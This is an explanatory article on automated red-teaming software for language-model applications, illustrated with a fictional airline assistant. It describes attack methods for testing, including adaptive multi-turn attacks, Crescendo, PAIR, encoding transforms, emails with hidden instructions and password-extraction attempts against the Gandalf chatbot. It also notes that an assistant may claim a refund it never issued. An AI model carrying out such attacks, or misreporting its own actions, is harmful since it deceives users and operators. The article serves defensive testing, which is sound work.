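# Interfaces for automated AI red-teaming tools and their tradeoffs

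## What does automated red-teaming software do, and what does the interface change?

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails before users or real attackers do. The practice comes from cybersecurity, where a red team plays the enemy. Definitions differ. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often in collaboration with the developers. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reserves the term for third-party evaluation, which, read strictly, would exclude companies' tests of their own products. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects that people now use the term for every kind of AI testing.

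Automated red-teaming software takes over the repetitive part of the work. It sends many test inputs to a system, scores the replies and reports which of them count as failures. (CSET's objection applies to some of this software too: a tool that sends a fixed list of prompts and counts the bad replies is close to a benchmark.)

The main reason to automate is that a language model can answer the same message differently each time, so a single refusal doesn't show that it will refuse again. Microsoft gave this as a reason in 2024, when it released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, an open-source program that its own red team had built. Testers have to try several strategies several times each to find even one type of harm in one chat window, so covering every harm and every kind of input by hand is slow. Microsoft reported that in an exercise on one of its Copilot assistants, the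 team picked a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. That comparison is Microsoft's own and covers speed, not how many serious failures the team found. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) adds that repeating an attack lets a team estimate how likely a failure is, whereas a single successful attack shows only that it can happen.

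*AdversaBench* (2026) credits Perez and colleagues with showing in 2022 that one language model can write test inputs for another at scale. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks had a higher success rate than manual ones on most challenges, though people sometimes did better on challenges that called for creative reasoning. Microsoft's red team similarly reserves manual probing for blind spots that its software would miss.

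### One test, from goal to report

Suppose that an airline puts a support assistant on its website. A language model reads the passenger's message and can call two functions, one that looks up bookings and one that issues refunds. Before launch, the airline's testers write down 40 goals. A *goal* is one specific failure that a test tries to produce, such as disclosing another passenger's booking or refunding a ticket that the fare rules make non-refundable. The testers choose goals as Bullwinkel and colleagues advise, starting from what the system can do and where it will operate, and only then asking how an attacker might cause a failure. The same model in a creative-writing app would need a quite different list.

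The software begins with an *attack*, the procedure that produces test inputs for a goal, in one message or over a whole conversation. For the first goal above, the attack might supply a message from somebody who claims to be travelling with the other passenger. A *transform* may then change the message, for instance by translating or encoding it. (PyRIT's word for a transform is "converter"; garak, an open-source scanner associated with Nvidia, uses "buff".) The software sends the result to the *target*, the AI model or application under test. A *scorer*, which is a rule or another model, then determines whether the reply counts as a failure. Finally, the software produces a report.

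Microsoft describes the same order for PyRIT. An attack takes a prompt, runs it through the converters and sends it to a target, and a scorer assesses the result. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) examined four tools, including PyRIT and garak, in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, and found that they share a design in which each attack comes with a matching scorer.

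A transform is worth running only if the target can undo it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may not understand text in base64, a common encoding, so attacks that rely on it would waste attempts. The choice of target matters more than the choice of transform. Whether the airline's assistant gives away a stranger's booking depends partly on how the model behaves and partly on whether the lookup function checks who is asking, and a test of the model alone cannot reach that function. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly argues that the field in general concentrates on how models behave and neglects how they work inside applications.

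### Static and adaptive attacks

A *static attack* sends inputs written in advance. In an *adaptive attack*, a model writes each new input after seeing the target's last reply. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) distinguishes the two by when the wording of each message becomes final, so an attack with several turns is still static if the attacker prepared every message before the session began.

Brokman and colleagues instead distinguish prompts taken from a stored dataset from prompts that a language model writes live, so they classify some attacks differently. If a model writes a new opening message for the airline's assistant but never sees the answer, the attack is "LLM-based" for Brokman and colleagues but still static by the test in *SEMA-Auto*. Whether the attacker gets feedback probably matters more to the airline, because an attacker can learn from the assistant's refusals.

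*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) writes the adaptive loop down formally. After $t$ turns the history of the conversation is

$$\mathcal{H}_t = \{(q_1, a_1), \dots, (q_t, a_t)\},$$

where each $q$ is a message from the attacker and each $a$ is the target's answer. The next message is

$$q_{t+1} = A(r, \mathcal{H}_t, \phi_t).$$

$A$ is the attacker model, $r$ is the category of risk under test, and $\phi_t$ is the feedback that a set of scorers produces after each turn. A static attack uses neither $\mathcal{H}_t$ nor $\phi_t$. Suppose the airline's assistant refuses the first request and asks for a booking reference. An adaptive attacker can respond to the question about the booking, while a scripted attack sends its second message unchanged even if it no longer makes sense.

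Mixtures exist. An attacker model may draft a plan before the session and revise it when a step fails.

Static attacks need no attacker model, and their results are easy to compare because every target receives the same inputs. But according to *AMT-X* (2026), static single-message tests systematically understate the risk from attackers who adapt.

### How a scorer decides

A rule-based scorer looks for particular words or patterns in the reply. The airline's testers could add a fictitious passenger to a test database and search every reply for that passenger's booking reference. This check takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it misses replies that reveal the passenger's flight number and date without the booking reference.

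A model-based scorer might catch that. It is a language model instructed to tell acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, and it may also receive the attack message and give a reason for its verdict. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that such scorers work well on simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields like medicine, where they bring in experts. Both kinds of scorer make mistakes often enough to change what a result means.

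The assistant's text may be unreliable evidence of whether it issued a refund, because it can announce a refund that it never issued, or issue one and describe it as something else. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) addresses this problem in tests of AI agents by using a scorer that inspects the state of the environment after each attack turn. For the airline, an equivalent scorer would check the refund records.

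In an adaptive attack, the scorer often does more than score replies. According to Brokman and colleagues, PyRIT's scorer also determines whether the conversation continues after each reply. If it wrongly marks a reply as a success, it can end an attack that had not yet succeeded. *SEMA-Auto* therefore treats the scorer inside the loop as part of the attack and uses a separate judge to score the final reply of every attack it compares.

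The result is usually an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or goals that the scorer counts as successful. The rate depends heavily on which of the two is counted. If the airline tries each of its 40 goals five times and 12 of the 200 attempts succeed, across six goals, the rate is 6% of attempts but 15% of goals.

### The engine and the interface

The *engine*, the part of the software that runs the test, does everything described so far. The *interface* is the part through which the tester directs the engine. In a small tool, the two may be one thing. PyRIT shows the difference well because it puts several interfaces over shared components.

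Microsoft's *User Guide* for PyRIT lists a library of components for people who write Python, a browser-based graphical interface called CoPyRIT, and a scanner. In CoPyRIT, a tester types messages to a target and looks through past attacks. The scanner comes as two command-line programs. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, one runs a whole test from a single command and the other suits interactive exploration. The Microsoft reference pages show that both call the same functions to load, run and print a test. The engine and the interface can also come from different organisations. For example, 0DIN's *Architecture* describes a web application that starts garak as a separate process and writes the results to its own database.

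A given message has the same effect on the airline's assistant whether it arrived from a script or a browser window. What the interface changes is which messages go out, how many, and who chose them. It can also change what the tester is able to reach. In CoPyRIT, the dialog for adding a target offers six types, all of them for OpenAI-style services, as the Microsoft guide to the interface explains. PyRIT as a whole also connects to custom web addresses and, through browser automation, to web applications, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT* overview. The airline's assistant is a web application, so a tester who knew only the dialog might conclude that PyRIT could not test it. (These guides predate version 1.0.0, which Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates to 24 July 2026, so the dialog may have changed since.)

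### Seven decisions

Every test depends on seven decisions, whichever interface is used. Someone makes each one, even if it was a developer who set a default long before the test.

| Decision | What it settles | A possible choice for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which model or application receives the messages | The whole assistant, with test copies of its booking and refund functions |
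| Goals | Which failures the test tries to produce | The 40 goals on the testers' list |
| Attacks | How the inputs come about | Adaptive conversations |
| Transforms | What happens to an input before it goes out | None, or translation into the passengers' languages |
| Scorer | What counts as a failure | A search for planted booking references, and a check of the refund records |
| Budget and stopping rule | How many attempts and turns, and when an attack ends | Five attempts per goal, at most ten turns each, ending at the first failure |
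| Form of report | What the reader sees, and which denominator the rates have | Results for each goal, with the full conversations |

The number of model calls grows quickly. Five attempts at each of 40 goals make 200 conversations, and ten turns in each make up to 2,000 messages to the assistant. If an attacker model writes every message and a model-based scorer reads every reply, the test takes up to 6,000 model calls, including the assistant's replies. Repeating the whole test with each of four transforms brings the total to as many as 30,000.

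An interface can fix a decision, set a default that the tester may change, or leave the decision open. PyRIT's scanner, for example, runs "scenarios", which are ready-made packages of attacks, goals and a scorer. Many scenarios can include a baseline for comparison, which sends each goal to the target without transforms or conversation. Microsoft's *Scenarios* explains that most include the baseline by default, though the tester can switch it off. The jailbreak scenario, which tries known ways around a model's safety training, leaves it out unless the tester asks for it. A scenario can also fix the decision by forbidding the baseline, in which case requesting it produces an error. This can be sensible, because the developers reserve it for tests where a plain single message would be a meaningless comparison. PyRIT leaves the choice of target open, so the tester must supply one.

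Testers can change a default, but a default that nobody looks at works just like a fixed decision. For example, RedTeamAgent, a PyRIT scenario, by default uses at most four goals from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. An airline that ran it with the defaults would get a success rate but learn nothing about how its system handles bookings or refunds.

### Four kinds of interface

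A *scanner* runs a ready-made set of attacks and scorers from a command, a settings file or a hosted service. A *framework* is a code library that the tester uses to assemble targets, attacks, transforms and scorers. A *graphical interface* is a visual application for setting up tests, talking to the target or reviewing results. In an *agentic interface*, an AI agent turns a plain-language request into a test, runs it and reports the results. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), the operator described the objectives of a 68-goal test in ordinary language, and the agent picked the attacks, transforms and scorers.

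These interfaces differ in *control*, meaning how many of the seven decisions the tester can make, and in the *expertise* they demand. One person seldom has all the kinds of expertise needed. The airline's refunds manager knows which refunds would be a disaster but may never have written code, while a security engineer may know how to code but not which refunds those are.

*Coverage* is how much of the relevant risks, attacks and system behaviours a test exercises. The number of prompts is a poor guide to it. According to *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), a useful run should reach distinct categories of threat and avoid repeating variants of one prompt. Forty rewordings of a request for a stranger's booking would fill the airline's list but test only one risk. More control does not guarantee more coverage either,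 since a tester who can set all seven decisions but has never read the fare rules may not think of the refund goals.

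## How does a ready-made scanner run a test?

A scanner comes with ready-made attacks and scorers, so the tester mainly has to connect it to a target and read the report. garak is a good example because its developers document most of its defaults. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) liken the tool to Nmap, a program that finds the machines on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses.

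### A garak run, step by step

The tester first chooses a *generator*, garak's term for the code that sends a prompt to the target and returns the reply. According to garak's *Getting Started*, a scan needs at least the type of service, such as OpenAI or Hugging Face (a site that hosts models), and usually a model name. The airline's assistant is not a model on a public service, so its testers would use garak's general connector for web services. This connector needs a short settings file that gives the assistant's web address, an access key, where the prompt goes in the request, and which response field holds the reply, according to garak's configuration guide.

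With this set-up, garak reads what the assistant writes but does not detect whether the assistant called the refund function. Derczynski and colleagues accept this limit and leave problems in the wider system, such as missing access controls, to other security tools.

The tester then selects *probes*. Each probe combines an attack with a goal and targets a single kind of failure. For example, one prompts the model for malicious code, and another is designed to make it recommend nonexistent software packages, whose names an attacker could then register. Unless the tester narrows the selection, garak runs every probe its developers have marked as active.

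Many probes work through a fixed list of prompts, but garak has had an adaptive one since at least 2024. Its attacker is GPT-2, a small, old language model that the developers fine-tuned on conversations in which people had got a model to write toxic text. In five-exchange conversations, it drew toxic replies from all seven models they tried, which are also old. The rates ranged from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. Derczynski and colleagues warn that the training conversations are public and that newer models may have trained on them as examples of what not to write, so garak can retrain the attacker on successful attacks from its own scans.

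None of the probes in the 2024 paper includes a request for a stranger's booking. According to garak's *FAQ*, testers have to write a plugin to add their own prompts. Some built-in probes may also produce "failures" that the airline doesn't mind. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model without a policy has no failure modes, because somebody must first decide what it should not do.

garak's newer *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* feature tries to build this idea into the tool. It separates an attack's technique from its *intent*, the behaviour the attack is meant to produce, so that a tester can try one technique on many behaviours. It also calls for checking whether the target shows the behaviour without being attacked, because if it does, the attack may have made no difference. In July 2026, the developers still described the feature as experimental and incomplete.

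Before sending prompts, garak can change them with transforms it calls buffs, but it applies none by default. If a tester turns on a buff, garak sends only the changed prompts unless another setting restores the originals. Without the originals, the tester can't tell whether a change, such as translation, made the assistant easier to attack.

garak sends each prompt five times. For probes that can adjust their own length, it aims for at most 256 prompts, which makes 1,280 replies for one probe. It also sends requests one at a time unless the tester changes that, so if the assistant takes two seconds to answer, a single probe of this size takes about 43 minutes.

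Garak then scores the replies with *detectors*. By default, it uses only each probe's primary detector. A detector gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, and garak counts a score of 0.5 or higher as a *hit*, meaning a successful attack. Some detectors look for keywords, others use a trained classifier, and the one for invented software packages checks whether the package exists in a public repository.

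The result of a test can depend on which detector is used. In the example run in garak's *Reading the results*, from 2023, GPT-2 produced 20 replies to a probe for profanity. A keyword detector for animal-related insults passed all 20. A detector for insults about mental disability flagged three of the same replies, and garak printed FAIL with a failure rate of 15%.

### What the report contains

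A run produces a full log of every prompt and reply, a shorter log of the hits, and a web page that summarises the scores. The summary groups the probes, for instance by the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in language-model applications. By default, each group gets the worst score among its probes, because an average could hide one serious failure among many passes.

garak's *Reporting* also describes a measure for attackers who keep trying. If $c$ of the $n$ replies to a prompt are hits, the chance that $k$ of those replies, drawn at random, include at least one hit is

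$$\text{hit@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If one of a prompt's five replies is a hit, then hit@1 is 20%, hit@3 is 60% and hit@5 is 100%. garak averages each value over all prompts and always reports the one for the full number of replies. So if each goal had one prompt, the report on the airline's earlier 200 attempts would show both the 6% success rate per attempt and the 15% success rate per goal.

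Every score also receives two grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One grade depends on the score itself and the other on how it compares with recent scores of other models. This comparison is slightly at odds with the 2024 paper, which calls it pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark because each tester can configure the run differently. The relative grade is probably fair only when the tester's settings resemble the ones the developers used for calibration, which are available as a ready-made file. The grade compares scores on the same probe, which is consistent with the FAQ's warning that scores from different probes cannot be compared.

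garak takes settings from five places. From highest priority to lowest, they are command-line options, the tester's settings file, a file for the whole machine, garak's core settings, and the defaults inside each plugin. Two colleagues who type the same command can therefore run different tests if one has a forgotten settings file on their machine. garak's command reference lists an option that prints the active settings without starting a scan, and that output is worth saving with the report.

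### PyRIT's scenarios and initialisers

A PyRIT scenario combines goals, attacks and a scorer. Microsoft supplies scenarios for harmful content, scams, leaked information and jailbreaks, among others.

One scenario, which imitates garak's encoding probe, shows why the parts have to match. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan*, it starts with the same data as garak, which consists of slurs and of scripts that attackers plant in web pages. It encodes each item in up to 17 ways and asks the target to decode it. The scorer then checks whether the reply repeats the original text. That scorer would be useless for a test of refunds, so a tester can't swap in new goals and keep the rest.

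A scenario's defaults can also make a test milder than its name suggests. In December 2025, Microsoft's scenario for its Foundry platform offered 23 strategies, which the tester could select by name or by difficulty. If the tester selected none, the scenario ran the group labelled "easy".

PyRIT also needs a target, which is the system it will test. An *initialiser* is a piece of set-up code that registers targets, scorers and other components so that a scenario can find them. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Initializers*, PyRIT loads files with addresses and access keys, sets up its database, and then runs the initialisers one after another. One built-in initialiser takes an address and a key and registers an OpenAI-style chat service as the target. The one-command scanner won't work without the default set of initialisers that Microsoft's configuration guide recommends.

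Initialisers can change a test in ways that a record of the command alone wouldn't show. For example, Microsoft's minimal example sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, to 0.9 for every OpenAI chat target.

The scanner's two programs differ mainly in what they keep between runs. As Microsoft's *PyRIT Command-Line Frontends* explains, `pyrit_scan` loads everything afresh, runs one scenario and exits. `pyrit_shell` loads once and keeps a session open, so the tester can run several scenarios quickly and compare their results. The airline's testers might use the shell to work out which strategies are worth running, then put the final command into a script.

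### Tools that generate tests from a description

In Promptfoo, an open-source tool with a paid enterprise edition, the tester describes the application instead of choosing from a list of attacks. The tester goes through a set-up wizard in a browser or terminal, then uses further commands to run the test and open the report. Developers can also keep the test in a settings file next to their code.

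Ian Webster, Promptfoo's co-founder and chief executive, writes in *Promptfoo vs Garak* that the tool analyses the application's instructions and purpose, then has AI models write thousands of attacks to fit. For a human-resources chatbot, these might include a request for colleagues' salaries or a message from someone claiming to be the chief executive. Given a description of the airline's assistant, Promptfoo would probably generate requests for other people's bookings, which a default garak run doesn't include.

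The attacks then depend on the description. If the airline's testers write "answers questions about flights" and forget the refunds, the tool is unlikely to attack them. Giskard, another testing tool, works in a similar way, and according to its guide, testers should be precise about what the application is for. Giskard's scan produces a suite of test cases, each with a starting message or short conversation and the checks that the reply must pass. Testers can save the suite and run it again. If the tool wrote new attacks for every release instead, testers couldn't tell whether a change in the score came from the application or from the attacks.

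PyRIT's `pyrit_scan` runs a built-in scenario from a single command, although Webster's *Promptfoo vs PyRIT* says that PyRIT requires Python scripting and takes hours to set up. His comparisons are undated, and that claim may have been true when he wrote it. Garak's adaptive probe holds whole conversations, although he describes garak as a library of static attacks that focuses on single-turn replies. His descriptions are more accurate for an application like the airline's, since garak needs a plugin for the airline's own goals and the documented way to add a custom scenario to PyRIT is to write a Python class. But Webster sells one of the products, and neither comparison reports an experiment in which tailored attacks found more failures than ready-made ones.

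### Forty goals in a scanner

Suppose the airline wants to attack the assistant in Spanish, German and Arabic, trying each goal five times in each language. Forty goals, three transforms and five repetitions make 600 conversations, or 15 for each goal. Adding the plain English messages as a baseline brings the total to 800.

In garak, the testers could write one probe with 40 prompts, one for each goal, and add a buff that translates each prompt into the three languages. Each conversation would consist of one message and one reply. Garak would treat the translations as 120 separate prompts, so the success rate would depend on what the testers count. If garak collects five replies to each prompt and the assistant gives away a booking only once, in German, the attack would succeed in 0.17% of replies, for 0.83% of prompts and for 2.5% of goals.

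How the testers divide the goals among probes also matters, because garak calculates a confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) only when there are at least 30 results. A single probe with 600 replies would get an interval, while forty probes with 15 replies each would show the airline which goals failed but without any intervals.

To repeat each attack five times with PyRIT, by contrast, the testers would run the `pyrit_scan` command five times and label the runs. The options that Microsoft listed for the command in December 2025 include a maximum number of retries, but PyRIT retries only after a technical error, not after a refusal.

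They would also need to check the scorer carefully. Microsoft's template for a custom scenario counts any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack. If the attacker asks for a stranger's booking and the assistant answers "Which booking do you mean?", the scorer records a successful attack even though the assistant has disclosed nothing.

The table sets the scanners' choices on the seven decisions against what the airline needs.

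| Decision | garak's default | PyRIT scanner's default | What the airline needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | None: the tester names it | None: the tester supplies it | The whole assistant, with test copies of its functions |
| Goals | Whatever each probe aims at | The scenario's own dataset | Its own 40 goals |
| Attacks | Every active probe | The scenario's default strategies | Adaptive conversations |
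| Transforms | None | Whichever the default strategies include | Three translations and a plain baseline |
| Scorer | The probe's primary detector | The scenario's scorer | A search for planted booking references, and a check of the refund records |
| Budget and stopping rule | Five replies per prompt | The scenario's limits, such as four goals in RedTeamAgent | Five repetitions of all 40 goals |
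| Form of report | Results by probe, with the worst score for each group | Printed results and a local database | Results for each goal |

The scanners let the user choose the target and preset almost everything else. The airline can change some of these presets, such as the number of repetitions in garak, with an option or a settings file. The goals and the scorer, which make the test specific to an airline, take more work to change in both tools.

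### Scans at every release

Because a single command can run a whole test, developers can include the test in their release process. Software teams commonly use a *pipeline*, a service that runs checks whenever somebody proposes or releases a change and can block the change if a check fails. The example in Giskard's *Run the Scan in CI* starts a scan for every proposed change and saves the results even if an earlier step fails. Webster reports that teams often run a small subset for each change and the full scan overnight, because large scans are slow.

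A pipeline usually decides whether a check has passed from the *exit code*, a number that a program returns when it ends. Zero conventionally means success. Microsoft's description of `pyrit_scan` lists zero for success and other values for errors, but doesn't connect the code to what the attacks found. On that description, a scan could finish properly and return zero, and the pipeline could let the release through, even though the assistant had handed over a booking in all 600 conversations.

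A run may finish without testing what the tester intended. In the example run that Microsoft published with the same program, the progress bar reached 100% even though the model never answered two prompts, which Azure's content filter had rejected for violent content.

A team that wants scans to block a bad release therefore needs a *gate*, a rule that turns findings into a pass or a fail. Webster says Promptfoo has one built in. garak's command reference lists no option that makes a run fail when it finds hits, so a script would have to read the report and apply the rule. For PyRIT, *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026) describes a wrapper that adds release gating and a settings file. vsriramdas, who works at Microsoft, notes that PyRIT supplies building blocks and not the pipeline.

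The obvious rule is to block the release after any failure at all. With a model-based scorer, this rarely works for long. If the scorer wrongly flags a harmless reply with probability $\varepsilon$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $N$ conversations is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^N.$$

With 600 conversations and an error rate of one in a thousand, the pipeline would block 45% of good releases. At one in a hundred, it would block nearly all of them. Giskard warns of the same problem and reports that teams often set a threshold instead.

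A worse problem for the airline is that a threshold on the overall failure rate can pass a release that fails one goal every time. Say the gate allows failures in up to 5% of conversations, which is 30 of the 600. If a new version of the assistant always refunds non-refundable tickets, that goal produces 15 failures, or 2.5% of conversations, and the release passes. The airline would do better to set a separate limit for each goal, and to set it to zero only where a rule-based scorer makes false alarms unlikely, as with the planted booking references.

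### Hosted scanners and where the data goes

A provider can also offer a scanner as part of its own platform. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*, the AI Red Teaming Agent brings PyRIT's attacks into Azure AI Foundry, a platform where companies build AI applications, so that teams can scan their models automatically. In July 2025 the agent was still a preview with no service guarantee, and Microsoft advised against using it for production workloads. As the title suggests, a tester could also start the scan from their own machine, so the categories "hosted" and "local" overlap.

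The PyRIT scenario with the 23 strategies exists partly so that Foundry's software can call PyRIT in a consistent way. A platform of this kind therefore uses much the same engine as the command line, but somebody else may have set the defaults. For example, garak and NVIDIA's platform, which can run garak, both have a setting called "lite" that is on by default. garak's guide describes it as a message cautioning that the run may not be thorough, but in NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema* it restricts the run to fast versions of the probes. A tester who relied on garak's guide might not realise that the platform had skipped the slower ones.

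Hosting also lets the provider see the replies, because its service sends the attacks and receives what comes back. The most successful attacks bring back the most sensitive text. If the airline scanned its live assistant and an attack revealed a booking, that booking would end up in the provider's records as well as in the report.

Running the scanner on the airline's own computers doesn't solve this problem. Giskard's pipeline example uses a key for OpenAI's service because a language model judges the replies. Some of garak's detectors also call outside services, and garak can upload its findings to the AI Vulnerability Database, a community archive, if the tester chooses. According to Webster, Promptfoo's enterprise edition can be installed entirely within a customer's own infrastructure. The airline can avoid most of the problem by using the test database of fictitious passengers that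 it already needs for its scorer, since an attack on that database can't disclose a real booking.

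## What can a tester control by writing code?

A framework leaves all seven decisions to the tester. It would appeal to the airline mainly because it gives control over the goals and the scorer, which are the hardest parts to change in a scanner. The airline's testers write a program that connects components from a library, and they write their own components where none fits. PyRIT is still a useful example because its scanner runs on the same components.

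### PyRIT's components

In its 2024 paper on PyRIT, Microsoft divides the library into datasets, converters, targets, scorers, orchestrators and memory.

A *dataset* holds prompts and templates. A template has a gap for a prompt, so the airline could wrap all 40 goals in the same cover story. PyRIT calls its transforms *converters*, and testers can stack them, for example by translating a message into German and then putting the German text into an image. Some converters use a language model and may word their output differently each time, so *memory*, the database that records every conversation, stores both the original message and the converted one.

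In PyRIT, a *target* is anything that can receive a prompt. Targets include the system under test (the "objective target"), the model that writes the attacks, and the model behind a scorer. Some targets aren't models. If the airline's assistant could read passengers' emails, one target could send an email with hidden instructions and another could then ask the assistant about that email.

A *scorer* returns true or false, a point on a scale, or a category. The *orchestrator* joins the other components into an attack, which may use up to half a dozen models to write and refine a conversation.

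Some of these details are out of date. In PyRIT's current documentation, an orchestrator is an "attack", and memory uses SQLite or Azure SQL instead of DuckDB, the database in the 2024 paper. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, version 0.10.0 also began to separate a goal, or "objective", from the prompt used to pursue it.

Microsoft compares the components to Lego bricks. The airline can replace one scorer with another and keep the rest of the attack. It can also use a target that only prints what it receives, so the testers can read the opening messages before sending any to the assistant. But the components don't always fit together. When Microsoft's developers wanted one target to take several separate prompts in a single request, they had to consider changing the architecture.

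### The adaptive loop

`RedTeamingAttack` is PyRIT's simplest adaptive attack. In outline, it works like this:

```
history and feedback start empty
repeat up to max_turns times:
    message = attacker(goal, history, feedback)
    message = converters(message)
    reply = target(message)
    success, feedback = scorer(goal, reply)
    add message and reply to history
    if success: stop and report success
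report failure
```

The tester can intervene at every line. The attacker needs a model and a set of instructions. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* advises using a model without content moderation, because a moderated one may refuse to write attacks. For the airline, the instructions matter at least as much as the model, because an attacker that knows the fare rules can invent a plausible reason for an exception. Testers can also write the first message themselves, or start from a prepared conversation in which the assistant has already looked up a booking.

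The default limit is ten turns. Microsoft's example uses two so that it runs quickly. The attacker opens with a harmless question, asks bluntly for dangerous instructions in its second message, and gets a refusal. PyRIT reports a failed attack after 16 seconds. A tester who copied the example without raising the limit would learn little about how well a target resists attacks over longer conversations.

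The scorer influences the loop most because it decides when the attack ends. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) reports that the PyRIT team's model-based scorers sometimes flagged off-topic replies as harmful and sometimes missed harmful content behind polite disclaimers. If the scorer misses a disclosure by the airline's assistant, the attacker continues after it has succeeded. It may then run out of turns, and the report will show a failed attack.

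Testers can decide whether the scorer's explanation goes back to the attacker. They can also save model calls by scoring only the last reply, but then the attack always runs to the turn limit. This is risky for the booking goals, because the scorer would miss a leak if the assistant disclosed a stranger's flight in turn three and refused everything in turn ten. PyRIT also has a wrapper that makes a scorer read the whole conversation, which Microsoft recommends for signals that emerge over several turns. For the airline, that would help when the assistant gives the flight number in one reply and the date in another.

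Other attacks run the loop differently. *Crescendo* starts with harmless messages and escalates gradually. If the target refuses, Crescendo returns to the point before the refusal and tries a different approach. *PAIR* runs several streams of attempts in parallel and refines the prompt in each. By default, it uses three streams with five refinements each, so it can send up to 15 prompts per goal. A tester can also queue several attacks on the same goal and have PyRIT stop at the first success.

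Some attacks work only with certain targets. Crescendo needs a target whose conversation history it can edit, according to Microsoft's reference pages. If the airline's assistant keeps the conversation on its own server, the tester can't remove a refusal from the history, and Crescendo won't run as designed. `RedTeamingAttack` doesn't need an editable history.

### What Microsoft reported in 2024

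In its paper, Microsoft reports 2024 results for its own tool, PyRIT, from a small demonstration and a case study of real work. It also reports that its red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, including tests of Copilot products. This is good evidence that professionals found the library usable, but Microsoft doesn't say how many failures PyRIT found or missed in those operations.

The demonstration used Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. It has ten levels, each with stronger defences. Microsoft's team wrote a target and scorers for the game and used GPT-4o as the attacker. PyRIT obtained the passwords for levels 1 to 4. Microsoft doesn't report the number of attempts or any results for the six harder levels. Gandalf was also fairly easy to attack because it answered each message without access to the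 earlier ones, while the attacker had access to the whole exchange.

In the printed conversations, the scorer accepted misspelled passwords. The password for level 1 was COCOLOCO, but in one conversation the chatbot gave it as "COLOLOCO" and the scorer returned "true". At level 3 the chatbot left a letter out of WAVELENGTH, and the scorer accepted that too. It had checked only whether the reply contained something presented as a password. An attacker could probably guess the correct spelling from either reply, so these were real leaks. But a comparison with the known password would have marked both as failures, and the scorer might also have accepted a password that the chatbot invented to get rid of the attacker.

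The case study concerns Phi-3, a family of models Microsoft was about to release openly. The red team looked for failures, the developers trained the models further to fix them, and they repeated the cycle. Over six weeks, the red team prepared datasets with hundreds of prompts and prompt-image pairs and tested candidate models on them. The work covered 15 categories of harm, including election misinformation and violent content, and PyRIT processed over a thousand prompts.

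For the text models in this 2024 operation, the team imitated attackers with two levels of skill. The low-skilled attacker asked for harmful content in plain English, either in one message or in automated conversations of several turns. The intermediate attacker used encodings, translations into less widely supported languages, and jailbreaks that were already public. This attacker also held more sophisticated, Crescendo-like conversations, which the team conducted by hand even though it had developed PyRIT.

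Harmful replies became less common in every category after several rounds of fixes. Microsoft warns that the percentages are inflated because the team wrote its prompts to provoke harmful replies. The decline is more informative than the percentages, although Microsoft doesn't say whether the team measured it with prompts that weren't used to develop the fixes. The paper gives no measured comparison to support its claim that PyRIT took much less time than manual testing.

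### A target and a scorer for the airline

Microsoft's *Creating Custom Targets* warns testers that they will often have to write a target for the system they are testing. The airline needs one that sends messages to a test copy of the assistant and restores the booking database before each new conversation. It also needs a scorer that looks at the refund records. In outline:

```
target(message, conversation):
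    if the conversation is new:
        restore the test database from a saved copy
    return the assistant's reply to the message

refund_scorer(goal, reply):
    look up refunds for the booking named in the goal
    return success if there is one, otherwise failure
```

The scorer receives the reply but does not use it, because only the records show whether the assistant issued a refund. "Failure" here means the attack failed.

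Without the reset, one conversation could distort the result of the next. If the first attack obtained a forbidden refund, the scorer would find that refund in the second conversation and report another success before the attacker had achieved anything. The refund function might also reject a second request for the same booking, which would make the assistant look safer than it is. The airline has to run one conversation at a time, as PyRIT does by default, or give each conversation its own copy of the database. Otherwise, one conversation might reset the database while another was still using it.

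Checking the refund records also makes it safe to score only the last turn of a refund attack, because a refund issued in turn three is still in the records at turn ten. Disclosures don't appear in those records, so the testers would still search for planted booking references to catch them, perhaps also using a model-based scorer.

Testers should be careful about what feedback the scorer gives the attacker. A bare "no refund issued" gives the attacker little useful information. A fuller explanation, such as "the assistant called the refund function, which rejected the fare class", would help much more, but a real passenger would never see that message. If the scorer passes it on, the test becomes one of an attacker with inside information. That may be worth testing, but testers should disclose it in their report.

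One attempt at each of the 40 goals takes at most 1,200 model calls, with up to three calls a turn and ten turns a conversation. If half the goals concerned refunds, the maximum would fall to 1,000, because the refund check doesn't call a model. These figures count each reply as one call, but an assistant that looks up a booking may call its model more than once before it answers.

### Inspect

*Inspect* is an open-source framework for evaluating AI models in general. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops it with Meridian Labs. An Inspect test has a dataset of samples, a *solver* that produces an answer to each sample, and a scorer. The simplest solver sends the input to the model once. A more elaborate solver might be an agent that uses tools over many turns.

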